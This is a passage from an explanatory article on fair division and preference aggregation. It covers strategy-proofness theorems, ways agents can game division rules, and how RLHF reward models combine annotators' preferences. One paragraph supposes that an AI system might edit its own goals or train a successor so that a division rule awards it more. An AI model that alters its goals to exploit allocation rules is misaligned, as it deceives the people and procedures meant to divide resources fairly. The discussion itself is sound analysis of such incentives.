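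Like Arrow's theorem, this one assumes that agents might rank the outcomes in any order. That assumption fails when agents care only about their own shares, because each agent is then indifferent between allocations that give it the same share. But similar results exist for such agents. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) considers indivisible objects when each agent can receive up to a fixed number of them. If that number is two or more, the only efficient rules under which no agent or group can gain by lying are sequential dictatorships, in which agents choose one after another.

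The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved an impossibility theorem for divisible resources in 1972. Schwartz (2016), in *Info in networked world*, describes Hurwicz's setting as an exchange economy with well-behaved utility functions, no externalities and no indivisible goods. In that setting, no rule can be efficient, be strategy-proof and leave every agent at least as well off as before trading. If everyone starts with an equal share of each resource, the last requirement is the equal-division guarantee.

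With a second resource, an efficient rule has to take into account how much energy each agent would give up for a unit of matter, and agents can lie about that. In the earlier market with equal budgets, Ben built 25 machines and Cal, who values energy and matter equally, got 100 units in total. Suppose Cal pretends that energy is worth 1.5 times as much to him as matter. The price of energy rises to 1.2 tokens and the price of matter falls to 0.8. Ben can then afford only 22.7 machines, and Cal gets 109 units. By exaggerating more, Cal could reduce Ben almost to the 16.7 machines that an equal split would allow, and raise his own total almost to 133 units.

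This lie works because Cal is half of the market. Among eight billion agents with equal budgets, one agent's lie would hardly move the prices, so the temptation to lie matters most when a few claimants are large or act together. Removing it completely means giving up something else. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, cite Takeshi Momi's finding that efficient and strategy-proof rules for exchange economies cannot guarantee every agent a positive amount.

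### One resource and irregular goals

Even with a single resource, an impossibility arises if an agent's satisfaction can fall and then rise again as its share grows. Arribillaga and Bonifacio give the example of farmers who lose a subsidy if their water allocation falls within a certain band. A farmer would rather have slightly less water and keep the subsidy, or enough extra water to make up for losing it. Arribillaga and Bonifacio proved in December 2025 that if agents can have any preferences with a single best amount, no rule that hands out the entire stock is efficient, strategy-proof and consistent with the equal-division guarantee.

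With two agents, choosing Ben's share also determines Cal's, so they are in effect voting on a single number. Their preferences about that number can be almost anything, so a theorem much like Gibbard and Satterthwaite's implies that one of them is a dictator. The dictator can choose a split that the other likes less than an equal one, which breaks the guarantee.

Suppose a rule for three agents passed all three tests. If the third agent's ideal were exactly a third of the stock, the guarantee would require the rule to give that agent a third, whatever the others reported. The rule would then divide the remaining two thirds between two agents and still pass the tests, which is impossible. Repeating this step extends the result to any larger number of agents.

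Arribillaga and Bonifacio also tried forbidding only obvious manipulations. A profitable lie is obvious if the worst result it could lead to is better for the liar than the worst result honesty could lead to. With two agents, this still leads to dictatorship if the rule is efficient and an agent's share depends on its own report only through its ideal amount. They found acceptable rules only by weakening efficiency to require just that all agents get their ideal amounts when these add up exactly to the stock. One such rule divides the stock equally in all other cases. If Ana's ideal were one unit and Ben and Cal each wanted all 100, Ana would get 33⅓.

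### The uniform rule

This impossibility doesn't arise when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that an agent benefits from more of the resource up to its ideal amount and becomes steadily worse off beyond it. If the ideal amounts add up to at least the stock, the uniform rule treats them as claims and applies constrained equal awards, so everyone gets the same amount, except that those with a lower ideal get only their ideal. Ana gets 1 unit, and Ben and Cal get 49.5 each. The result is the same even though extra units would be useless to Ana rather than harmful.

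Nobody can gain by lying. If Ben reports any ideal above 49.5, he still gets 49.5, and if he reports a lower one, he gets less. Ana already has everything she wants. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that, with single-peaked preferences, this is the only efficient and strategy-proof rule under which agents' names make no difference. Stephen Ching later showed that the condition on names can be weakened to equal treatment of agents with the same preferences.

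The rule is also consistent. If Ana takes her unit and leaves, applying the rule again to the remaining 99 units does not change Ben's or Cal's share. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) uses consistency in another characterisation of the rule.

A similar rule works when society limits how much any group can hold. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, discusses four partners who divide 100 shares in a company, where no pair may hold more than 66. They want 10, 15, 35 and 40, which add up to 100, but the last two cannot hold 75 together. The uniform-gains rule starts from 25 each and moves everyone as evenly as possible towards their ideal. Each partner moves by 8 shares, to 17, 17, 33 and 33. Chen proves that for two to six agents and any constraint of this kind that treats them alike, this is the only efficient,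 symmetric and strategy-proof rule. It is not known whether these three conditions also single out the rule for larger groups.

The uniform rule ignores Cal's factor of ten, even if it is real. The rule is also no longer efficient when there are several resources. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) finds that applying it to each resource separately remains strategy-proof but misses beneficial trades. In the example with energy and matter, Ben and Cal would each get half of both resources, so Ben would build 16.7 machines instead of 25. Still, any other strategy-proof rule that makes some agents better off makes others worse off in some case.

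### Gaming the range-normalised sum

Range normalisation is easy to manipulate even with one resource. When Ben and Cal report honestly, they tie for the 99 units that Ana leaves. Ben can break the tie in his favour by slightly understating how much he wants. If he falsely reports that 99 units would satisfy him completely, each unit counts for 1/99 on his scale and only 1/100 on Cal's, so Ben gets all 99.

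Cal can answer by reporting that 98 units would satisfy him, which gives him 98 and leaves Ben with 1. They can keep undercutting each other until both claim to be satisfied by 49.5 units, and each gets that amount. If these are the only lies available, lying by both leads to an equal split, which the rule ranks no higher than any other split.

But if Cal claims to be satisfied by 49.5 units, Ben can tell a bolder lie and claim that any amount below 98 is useless to him. Giving 98 units to Ben and 1 each to Ana and Cal produces a normalised total of 2.02, compared with 2 for giving Cal his 49.5, so Ben gets the 98 units.

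Under other rules, agents can gain from different lies. Under leximin, Cal could increase his share from 9 units to 49.5 by hiding that he gets ten times as much utility from each unit as the other agent. Under the Nash rule, an agent with logarithmic utility who shares 10^20 stars with Ben could increase its share from 2.3 to 50 per cent by pretending that each additional star is worth as much to it as the last.

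### Reading goals instead of asking

A decision-maker that could read agents' goals directly, without relying on their reports, could use Ben's and Cal's true goals to calculate the division that a market with equal budgets would produce. That division would be efficient and meet the equal-division guarantee. Hurwicz's theorem would no longer rule this out, because Cal could not pretend to prefer energy.

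Reading the agents' goals would also weaken Arrow's theorem, although that theorem has nothing to do with lying. Independence restricts how a procedure's results can differ between sets of preferences, so it restricts nothing if only one set can occur. In the 1970s, economists proved versions for a single set, which require a procedure to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the agents' preferences about them follow the same pattern. That condition is easy to reject, because taking from the rich to give to the poor can follow the same pattern as the reverse when each person wants more. There is still some reason to test a procedure on preferences that nobody has, because the decision-maker may misread the agents.

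A more serious problem is that agents could change their goals. Suppose Ben wants as many temples as possible. Instead of lying about his goal under range normalisation, he could alter himself so that 99 units' worth of temples really would satisfy him. Even a perfect mind reader would then find that he is telling the truth and give him the 99 units. He would use them for temples, so the change would also serve his original goal. An AI system might edit itself or train a successor in this way, and a designer could choose a new system's goals with the division in mind.

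A rule that rewards an agent for lying about its goal also rewards it for actually changing that goal, as long as the altered agent would still use its share as the original wanted. Strategy-proofness is therefore valuable even if no agent lies. Under the uniform rule, for example, Ben has no more reason to change his goal than to misreport it. A change may not help if the altered agent would use its share differently. If Cal altered himself to value energy more than matter, his new self might trade away units that his old self wanted to keep.

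The decision-maker could instead use the goals that agents had on some past date, before anyone knew the rule. This would prevent deliberate changes, but it would also ignore sincere ones, such as Ana's new interest in restoring forests. It would also leave open how to treat agents created after that date. Allowing only sincere changes would require the decision-maker to judge why each goal changed, which is much harder than identifying the current goal.

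### Fair chances and fair results

Chance creates another conflict, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a unit is worth the same to Ben and Cal, and splitting the 100 units between them would waste two. The decision-maker can give them 49 each or toss a coin to decide who gets all 100.

| | Heads | Tails | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 49 each | 49 each | 49 |
| Toss | Ben 100, Cal 0 | Ben 0, Cal 100 | 50 |

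Both agents prefer the coin toss for all 100 to a certain 49 each. But someone who cares about equal results may think that 49 each is better than 100 for one and nothing for the other. On that view, the equal split turns out better whichever way the coin lands. Three plausible principles therefore conflict: follow unanimous preferences, choose an option that turns out better whatever happens, and accept a small loss in total for a much more equal result.

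Harsanyi's utilitarian gives up the third principle and tosses the coin. A prioritarian who applies the formula to final results gives up the first principle, and one who applies it to expected utilities gives up the second. The prioritarian who considers final results can assure Cal that he won't end up with nothing, but both agents wanted to take the risk. The choice depends on whether fairness concerns people's prospects or the lives they end up living.

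Valuing fair chances also raises the question of when to stop tossing the coin. In Diamond's kidney case, once the first patient has won the toss, the decision-maker can either hand over the kidney or toss again. If only future chances matter, another toss is fairer than handing over the kidney, so the tossing never ends. A defender of this view can reply that the second patient has already had a fair chance. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the fairness of an outcome depend partly on its history.

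The conflict disappears if splitting the stock wastes nothing and neither agent gains more from each extra unit as its share grows. Giving Ben and Cal 50 units each then provides equal prospects and equal results, and neither would prefer to toss a coin. The conflict returns when an agent needs more than half the stock to achieve anything. Letting a randomly chosen agent decide, as in the proposal described earlier, is strategy-proof but usually makes the results as unequal as possible.

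### The rules compared

The table compares the main rules when agents care only about their own shares. For each resource, an agent either has a fixed limit on how much it can use or has no limit, and getting more never harms it. The two bargaining rules use a fallback in which nobody gets anything. If the fallback were an equal split, they would provide the equal-division guarantee. Only the uniform rule and the market with equal budgets pass all four tests, and only when there is a single resource.

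| Rule | Efficient | Independent of utility scales | Equal-division guarantee | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | only with one resource and no satiable agents | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform rule, applied to each resource | only with one resource | yes | yes | yes |
| Market with equal budgets | yes | yes | yes | only with one resource |
| Agents choose in a fixed order | yes | yes | no | yes |
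| Nash | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | only with one resource | yes | no | no |
| Range-normalised sum | yes | yes | no | no |
| Utilitarian sum | yes | no | no | no |
| Leximin | yes | no | no | no |

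## How present AI systems combine preferences and divide goods

Companies that train language models on human feedback combine many people's preferences by a rule, whether or not they chose it deliberately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), after a model has learned to predict text, annotators compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one in each pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to score answers. They then adjust the language model to favour answers with high scores. Each answer gets a single score even when annotators want different things, so that score has to represent all of their preferences.

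### From choices to a single score

The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that an annotator picks answer a over answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. If 70 per cent prefer a, the fitted lead is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The formula treats the annotators as interchangeable, so the other 30 per cent count as random error around a shared opinion.

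Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them exactly as the Borda count voting rule does if data are unlimited and each answer has its own score. An answer's Borda score here is its average success rate, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, the formula must predict this rate correctly for every answer, since otherwise moving an answer's fitted score up or down would improve the fit. A higher fitted score always means a higher predicted rate, so the two rankings agree. Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

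Many developers first replace the individual choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. An answer's rank then depends on how many head-to-head contests it wins (the Copeland rule), regardless of whether the losing side in each contest had 1 per cent or 49 per cent of the votes.

Suppose ten annotators compare two answers about how to use a shared stock of resources, one for building parks and one for building telescopes. Seven prefer parks by 1 point of utility each, and three prefer telescopes by 10 points each. Telescopes give the larger total, by 30 to 7. But if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, parks win 70 per cent of the comparisons and get the higher score. The annotators would make the same choices if the three preferred telescopes by only 0.1 points each, and then parks would give the larger total.

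People are less consistent about things they hardly care about, so their choices do carry some information about how strong their preferences are. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes each annotator separately, each of the seven picks parks only 73 per cent of the time, while the three almost always pick telescopes. The overall share for parks falls to 51.2 per cent, which is still a majority. It would stay at about 51 per cent even if the three cared a thousand times as much, because they already pick telescopes almost every time. The seven also have a reason to misreport, since picking parks every time would raise the share back to 70 per cent.

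The last stage of training can widen the gap. In the standard version, training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(β × lead), where the lead is the difference between their scores and β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If both answers start equally likely, a lead of 0.85 gives the parks answer a 70 per cent chance when β is 1 and a 98.6 per cent chance when β is 5.

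Asking annotators for slightly more information could help a great deal. With only one comparison from each annotator, developers cannot tell whether a population is indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out what types of people there are and how many of each. Developers could then apply any welfare rule. The time people take to answer also gives some information about how strongly they feel.

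### Near-copies, cycles and unanimous preferences

Under Borda's rule, adding a near-copy of one answer can change how the others rank, and language models produce near-copies constantly by rewording. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to B, 55 per cent prefer A to C, and 70 per cent prefer B to C. Against a random alternative, A wins 57.5 per cent of the time and B wins 55 per cent, so A ranks first. The developers then add a paraphrase of C that everyone likes exactly as much as C. A's average falls to 56.7 per cent and B's rises to 60 per cent, so B ranks first even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

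This resembles the case of the ten Cals, but with extra options instead of extra claimants. One remedy is to give an answer less weight when many other answers are similar to it, but someone then has to decide which answers count as similar.

A single score also imposes a ranking on preferences that may not have one. In the earlier cycle among telescopes, parks and computers, Borda gives all three the same score. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a model to answer in a way that no other way of answering beats on average in pairwise comparisons. (It is named after Nash's work on games, not his bargaining rule.) In the cycle, the model would give each answer a third of the time.

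Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee of any method that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, the method may achieve only about 2/η of the largest possible total utility. The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more decisive, because a person who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. With only two options, Nash learning would choose parks every time.

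The match with Borda at least ensures that an answer everyone prefers gets the higher score. But that result assumes that developers can set each answer's score separately, whereas a real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) examines how sharing parameters can reverse even a unanimous preference. In a numerical version of the paper's smallest example, one person values the second of two features ten times as much as the first.

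| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the person | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The reward model has one weight for each feature, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. A differs greatly from B and C on the first feature, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on that feature. The model then ranks C slightly below B, although the person prefers C. With several people, the example works without a limit on the weights, because disagreements between people penalise large weights in much the same way.

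A reversal remains possible even with richer reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of fixed size. They are especially interested in training on written principles, where each principle acts like a voter. In that setting, an answer could score higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Better data can help, because a linear reward model always respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and all the differences have the same length. Even then, it can go against a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault, since following the majority exactly would mean switching completely from one group's wishes to the other's when the split passed 50 per cent. Their proofs show that reversals can happen, but not how often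 they do in deployed systems.

### Putting a floor under each person's losses

If developers knew each person's preferences, they could choose a rule openly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a way to do this in four steps:

1. Describe every option by a list of features, and estimate from each person's own choices how much weight that person gives each feature.
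2. For each question the model will face, take the difference in features between the two options and multiply it by the model's chance of picking the first, minus one half.
3. Average the results over all the questions. This gives the model's impact, a list of how much of each feature it delivers compared with choosing at random.
4. Multiply a person's weights by the impact, feature by feature, and add up. The result is how much that person gains or loses.

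Each person's gain is proportional to the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex region with flat sides. This makes it routine to calculate the largest total gain, with or without a guaranteed minimum for each person. The choice between parks and telescopes shows what people stand to gain or lose when it is the only decision in the model.

| How the model answers | Chance of telescopes | Each of the seven | Each of the three | Total |
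|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | −0.5 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Largest total, nobody below −0.1 | 60% | −0.1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Largest total, nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF, reliable annotators, β = 1 | 30% | 0.2 | −2 | −4.6 |
| RLHF, reliable annotators, β = 5 | 1.4% | 0.49 | −4.9 | −11.2 |

Both versions of RLHF do worse than a coin toss here. The first has the same effect as following a randomly chosen annotator on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds generally when the training questions resemble the ones the model will face and nothing pushes the model further towards high scores. Choosing annotators at random works very badly when a large majority cares a little and a small minority cares a lot.

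Floors seem to require a large sacrifice in this example because there is only one question, so a loss on it can't be made up on another. Suppose half the questions are instead about whether to build a clinic, which everyone prefers by 1 point to the alternative. The model can then always choose telescopes and the clinic. The seven break even overall, so a floor of zero doesn't change what the model chooses.

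A floor also gives people a new reason to exaggerate. If each of the seven claimed to lose 2 points instead of 1, the floor of −0.1 would cut the chance of telescopes from 60 to 55 per cent. The paper includes the option of setting the floor as a fraction of the most that each person could gain. This avoids the problem because doubling every reported value would not change the result.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on four sets of real choices:

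- which of two patients should get a kidney, with about 400 comparisons from each respondent
- which organisation should receive donated food, with 45 comparisons from each of 19 people involved in a Pittsburgh food charity
- which of two language model responses is better, from 2,387 annotators
- whom a vehicle should spare in the trolley problems of the Moral Machine, a website that collected millions of people's answers.

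On the language model responses, maximising total welfare, RLHF and the random-annotator rule each left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this reduction came from protecting a few people. The method protects them by giving them extra weight in the sum, so it sets the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, but only after someone has chosen the floor. A floor can also apply to a group's average, which reduces average welfare less but may hide large losses within the group.

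The random-annotator rule lost 15.7 per cent of the largest possible total on kidneys, 26.0 per cent on model responses, 31.0 per cent on food and 41.8 per cent on the trolley problems. The loss was smallest where majorities were largest. These figures give a sense of how much a rule can lose by ignoring strength of preference, though they don't measure how much floors reduce the total.

The numbers depend on a comparison between people that the method does not justify. If the estimated weights are added up without adjustment, a person who chooses consistently counts for more than someone with the same opinions who chooses hastily. The method also assumes that a feature's value is linear. In a check that allowed gains to shrink or grow, the fit clearly improved only for the kidney choices, and treating those preferences as linear reduced total welfare by about 1 per cent. The quantities people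 chose among were far too small to show whether their gains would eventually stop.

### Giving each group its share over time

A model makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so a group that loses one decision may lose them all. Suppose a system ranks applicants by a weighted score. Sixty per cent of people want one set of weights, and 40 per cent want the same weights with the signs reversed. Averaging the weights gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's weights, which produces the majority's ranking every time.

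In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) instead average directions, using an angular mean that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the directions people want. The two groups' directions are 180 degrees apart, so the compromise lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 from the minority's. If applicants' features are spread evenly in all directions, the chance that a group agrees with the compromise's ranking of any two applicants is 1 minus the angle between its direction and the compromise divided by 180. The majority therefore agrees 60 per cent of the time and the minority 40 per cent. They prove that under this assumption every group agrees with at least its proportional share of comparisons in the long run, however many groups there are.

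For rivals such as Ben and Cal, this compromise is the closest thing to an equal split when each decision has only one winner. But a direction 72 degrees away from the majority's puts most of its weight on a feature that neither group cares about, so it settles their disputes much as a coin toss would. That may be acceptable if the feature is the date of application but unacceptable if it is the applicant's age.

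The researchers tested several rules on three data sets like those that Wojtowicz and colleagues used. People's views in the original data were similar enough that the rules hardly differed, so they also made harder versions by keeping only the two features that divided people most. They report results as multiples of each person's proportional share. Dividing a result by the number of people gives the fraction of comparisons on which the worst-treated person agreed with the ranking.

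| Data | People | Ordinary average, original data | Ordinary average, two features | Angular mean, two features | Rule that adjusts to each batch, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 19 | 58% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Kidneys | 404 | 33% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 19% |
| Trolley problems | 137 | 81% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 22% |

The angular mean meets its target in every case, but the target is very low for one person among hundreds. Someone who agrees with 0.8 per cent of the rankings has more than three times their proportional share and still loses almost every time. The rule in the last column works far better for them because it reduces people's influence within a batch as they get their way, but nobody can state in advance how much weight each feature will carry.

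### When a model does the dividing

Researchers were testing how AI systems divide money or goods before language models were good enough to argue about fairness. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published in 2022 by a DeepMind team led by Raphael Koster, describes a game in which four players received unequal sums and chose how much to pay into a common fund, which grew and was then shared out. The team trained an AI system to find a sharing rule that players would vote for, and a majority preferred its rule to ones designed by humans. The rule paid players largely according to what share of their own money they had contributed. Because the system was trained to win votes, the result shows that its rule was popular, but a popular rule can still treat a minority badly.

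The same group later trained a system to manage a common pool that lasted only if people gave something back. The system was more generous when the pool was full and temporarily cut off those who kept everything. Other researchers have moved from dividing money to finding agreement. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas machine, which mediates discussion to help groups reach shared positions.

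Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave several language models problems about dividing goods, taken from earlier experiments with human subjects. The models divided the goods differently from people and failed to use money to even out unequal shares.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of agents debate how to treat groups of eight hospital patients. A typical case had three intensive care beds, two ventilators, three surgery slots, 80 hours of nursing and limited supplies of two medicines. One agent drew on documents about an ethical theory. Its opponent either had no such guidance or had instructions to put some patients last because of traits such as age, race or income. Combining 50 groups of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent gave 600 debates of three rounds each. The agents ran on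 Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, 2024 models that are far behind current ones.

The agents often served their assigned theory less well than agents with a different one did. These are the results against the unguided opponent:

| Theory | Its measure | Agent with that theory | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | expected survival (higher is better) | 5.17 | 5.54 (prioritarian) |
| Egalitarian | inequality (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.131 (care ethics) |
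| Rawlsian | needs met for the worst-off patient (higher is better) | 0.668 | 0.743 (prioritarian) |

Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models tend to prioritise the disadvantaged whatever their instructions. The agents may instead be poor at optimising. The scoring may also matter, because a need counts as met if the patient gets any amount at all. An agent could therefore score well by giving everyone a few minutes of nursing.

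The biased agents gave up little. When the other agent was Rawlsian, the biased agent's final proposal met only 6 per cent of the worst-off patient's needs, while the Rawlsian's met 59 per cent. Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can lead to a joint division fairer than either agent would have reached alone. Their main results do not support this, because those results give separate scores for the two agents' final proposals and none for a joint one.

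The paper is also inconsistent about Arrow's theorem. It says in one place that debate "sidesteps" the impossibility and in another that debate "navigates rather than resolves" it. Neither description fits well. Arrow's conditions must hold for every possible set of rankings, so testing a procedure on 50 groups of patients cannot show that it meets them. The debates also start from a measure of need that is comparable between patients, and any rule that used this measure could escape the theorem without a debate. And if the two agents never agree, there is no collective decision to test.

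A patient's score stops at 1 when every need is met, so all eight patients resemble Ana rather than Ben or Cal. The agents had a small stock to divide among them. The agents' proposals are evidence of how two models rank urgent needs, but not of how a model would treat a claimant who can always use more. Chaki and colleagues describe such a claimant in a puzzle about dividing a cake. Alex enjoys each slice more than the last, while Eli only wants to be included and is content with a crumb. The utilitarian rule gives Alex the whole cake, and maximin requires that Eli get some. The paper uses the puzzle only to explain why ethical theories disagree, and the models were not given it in the debates.
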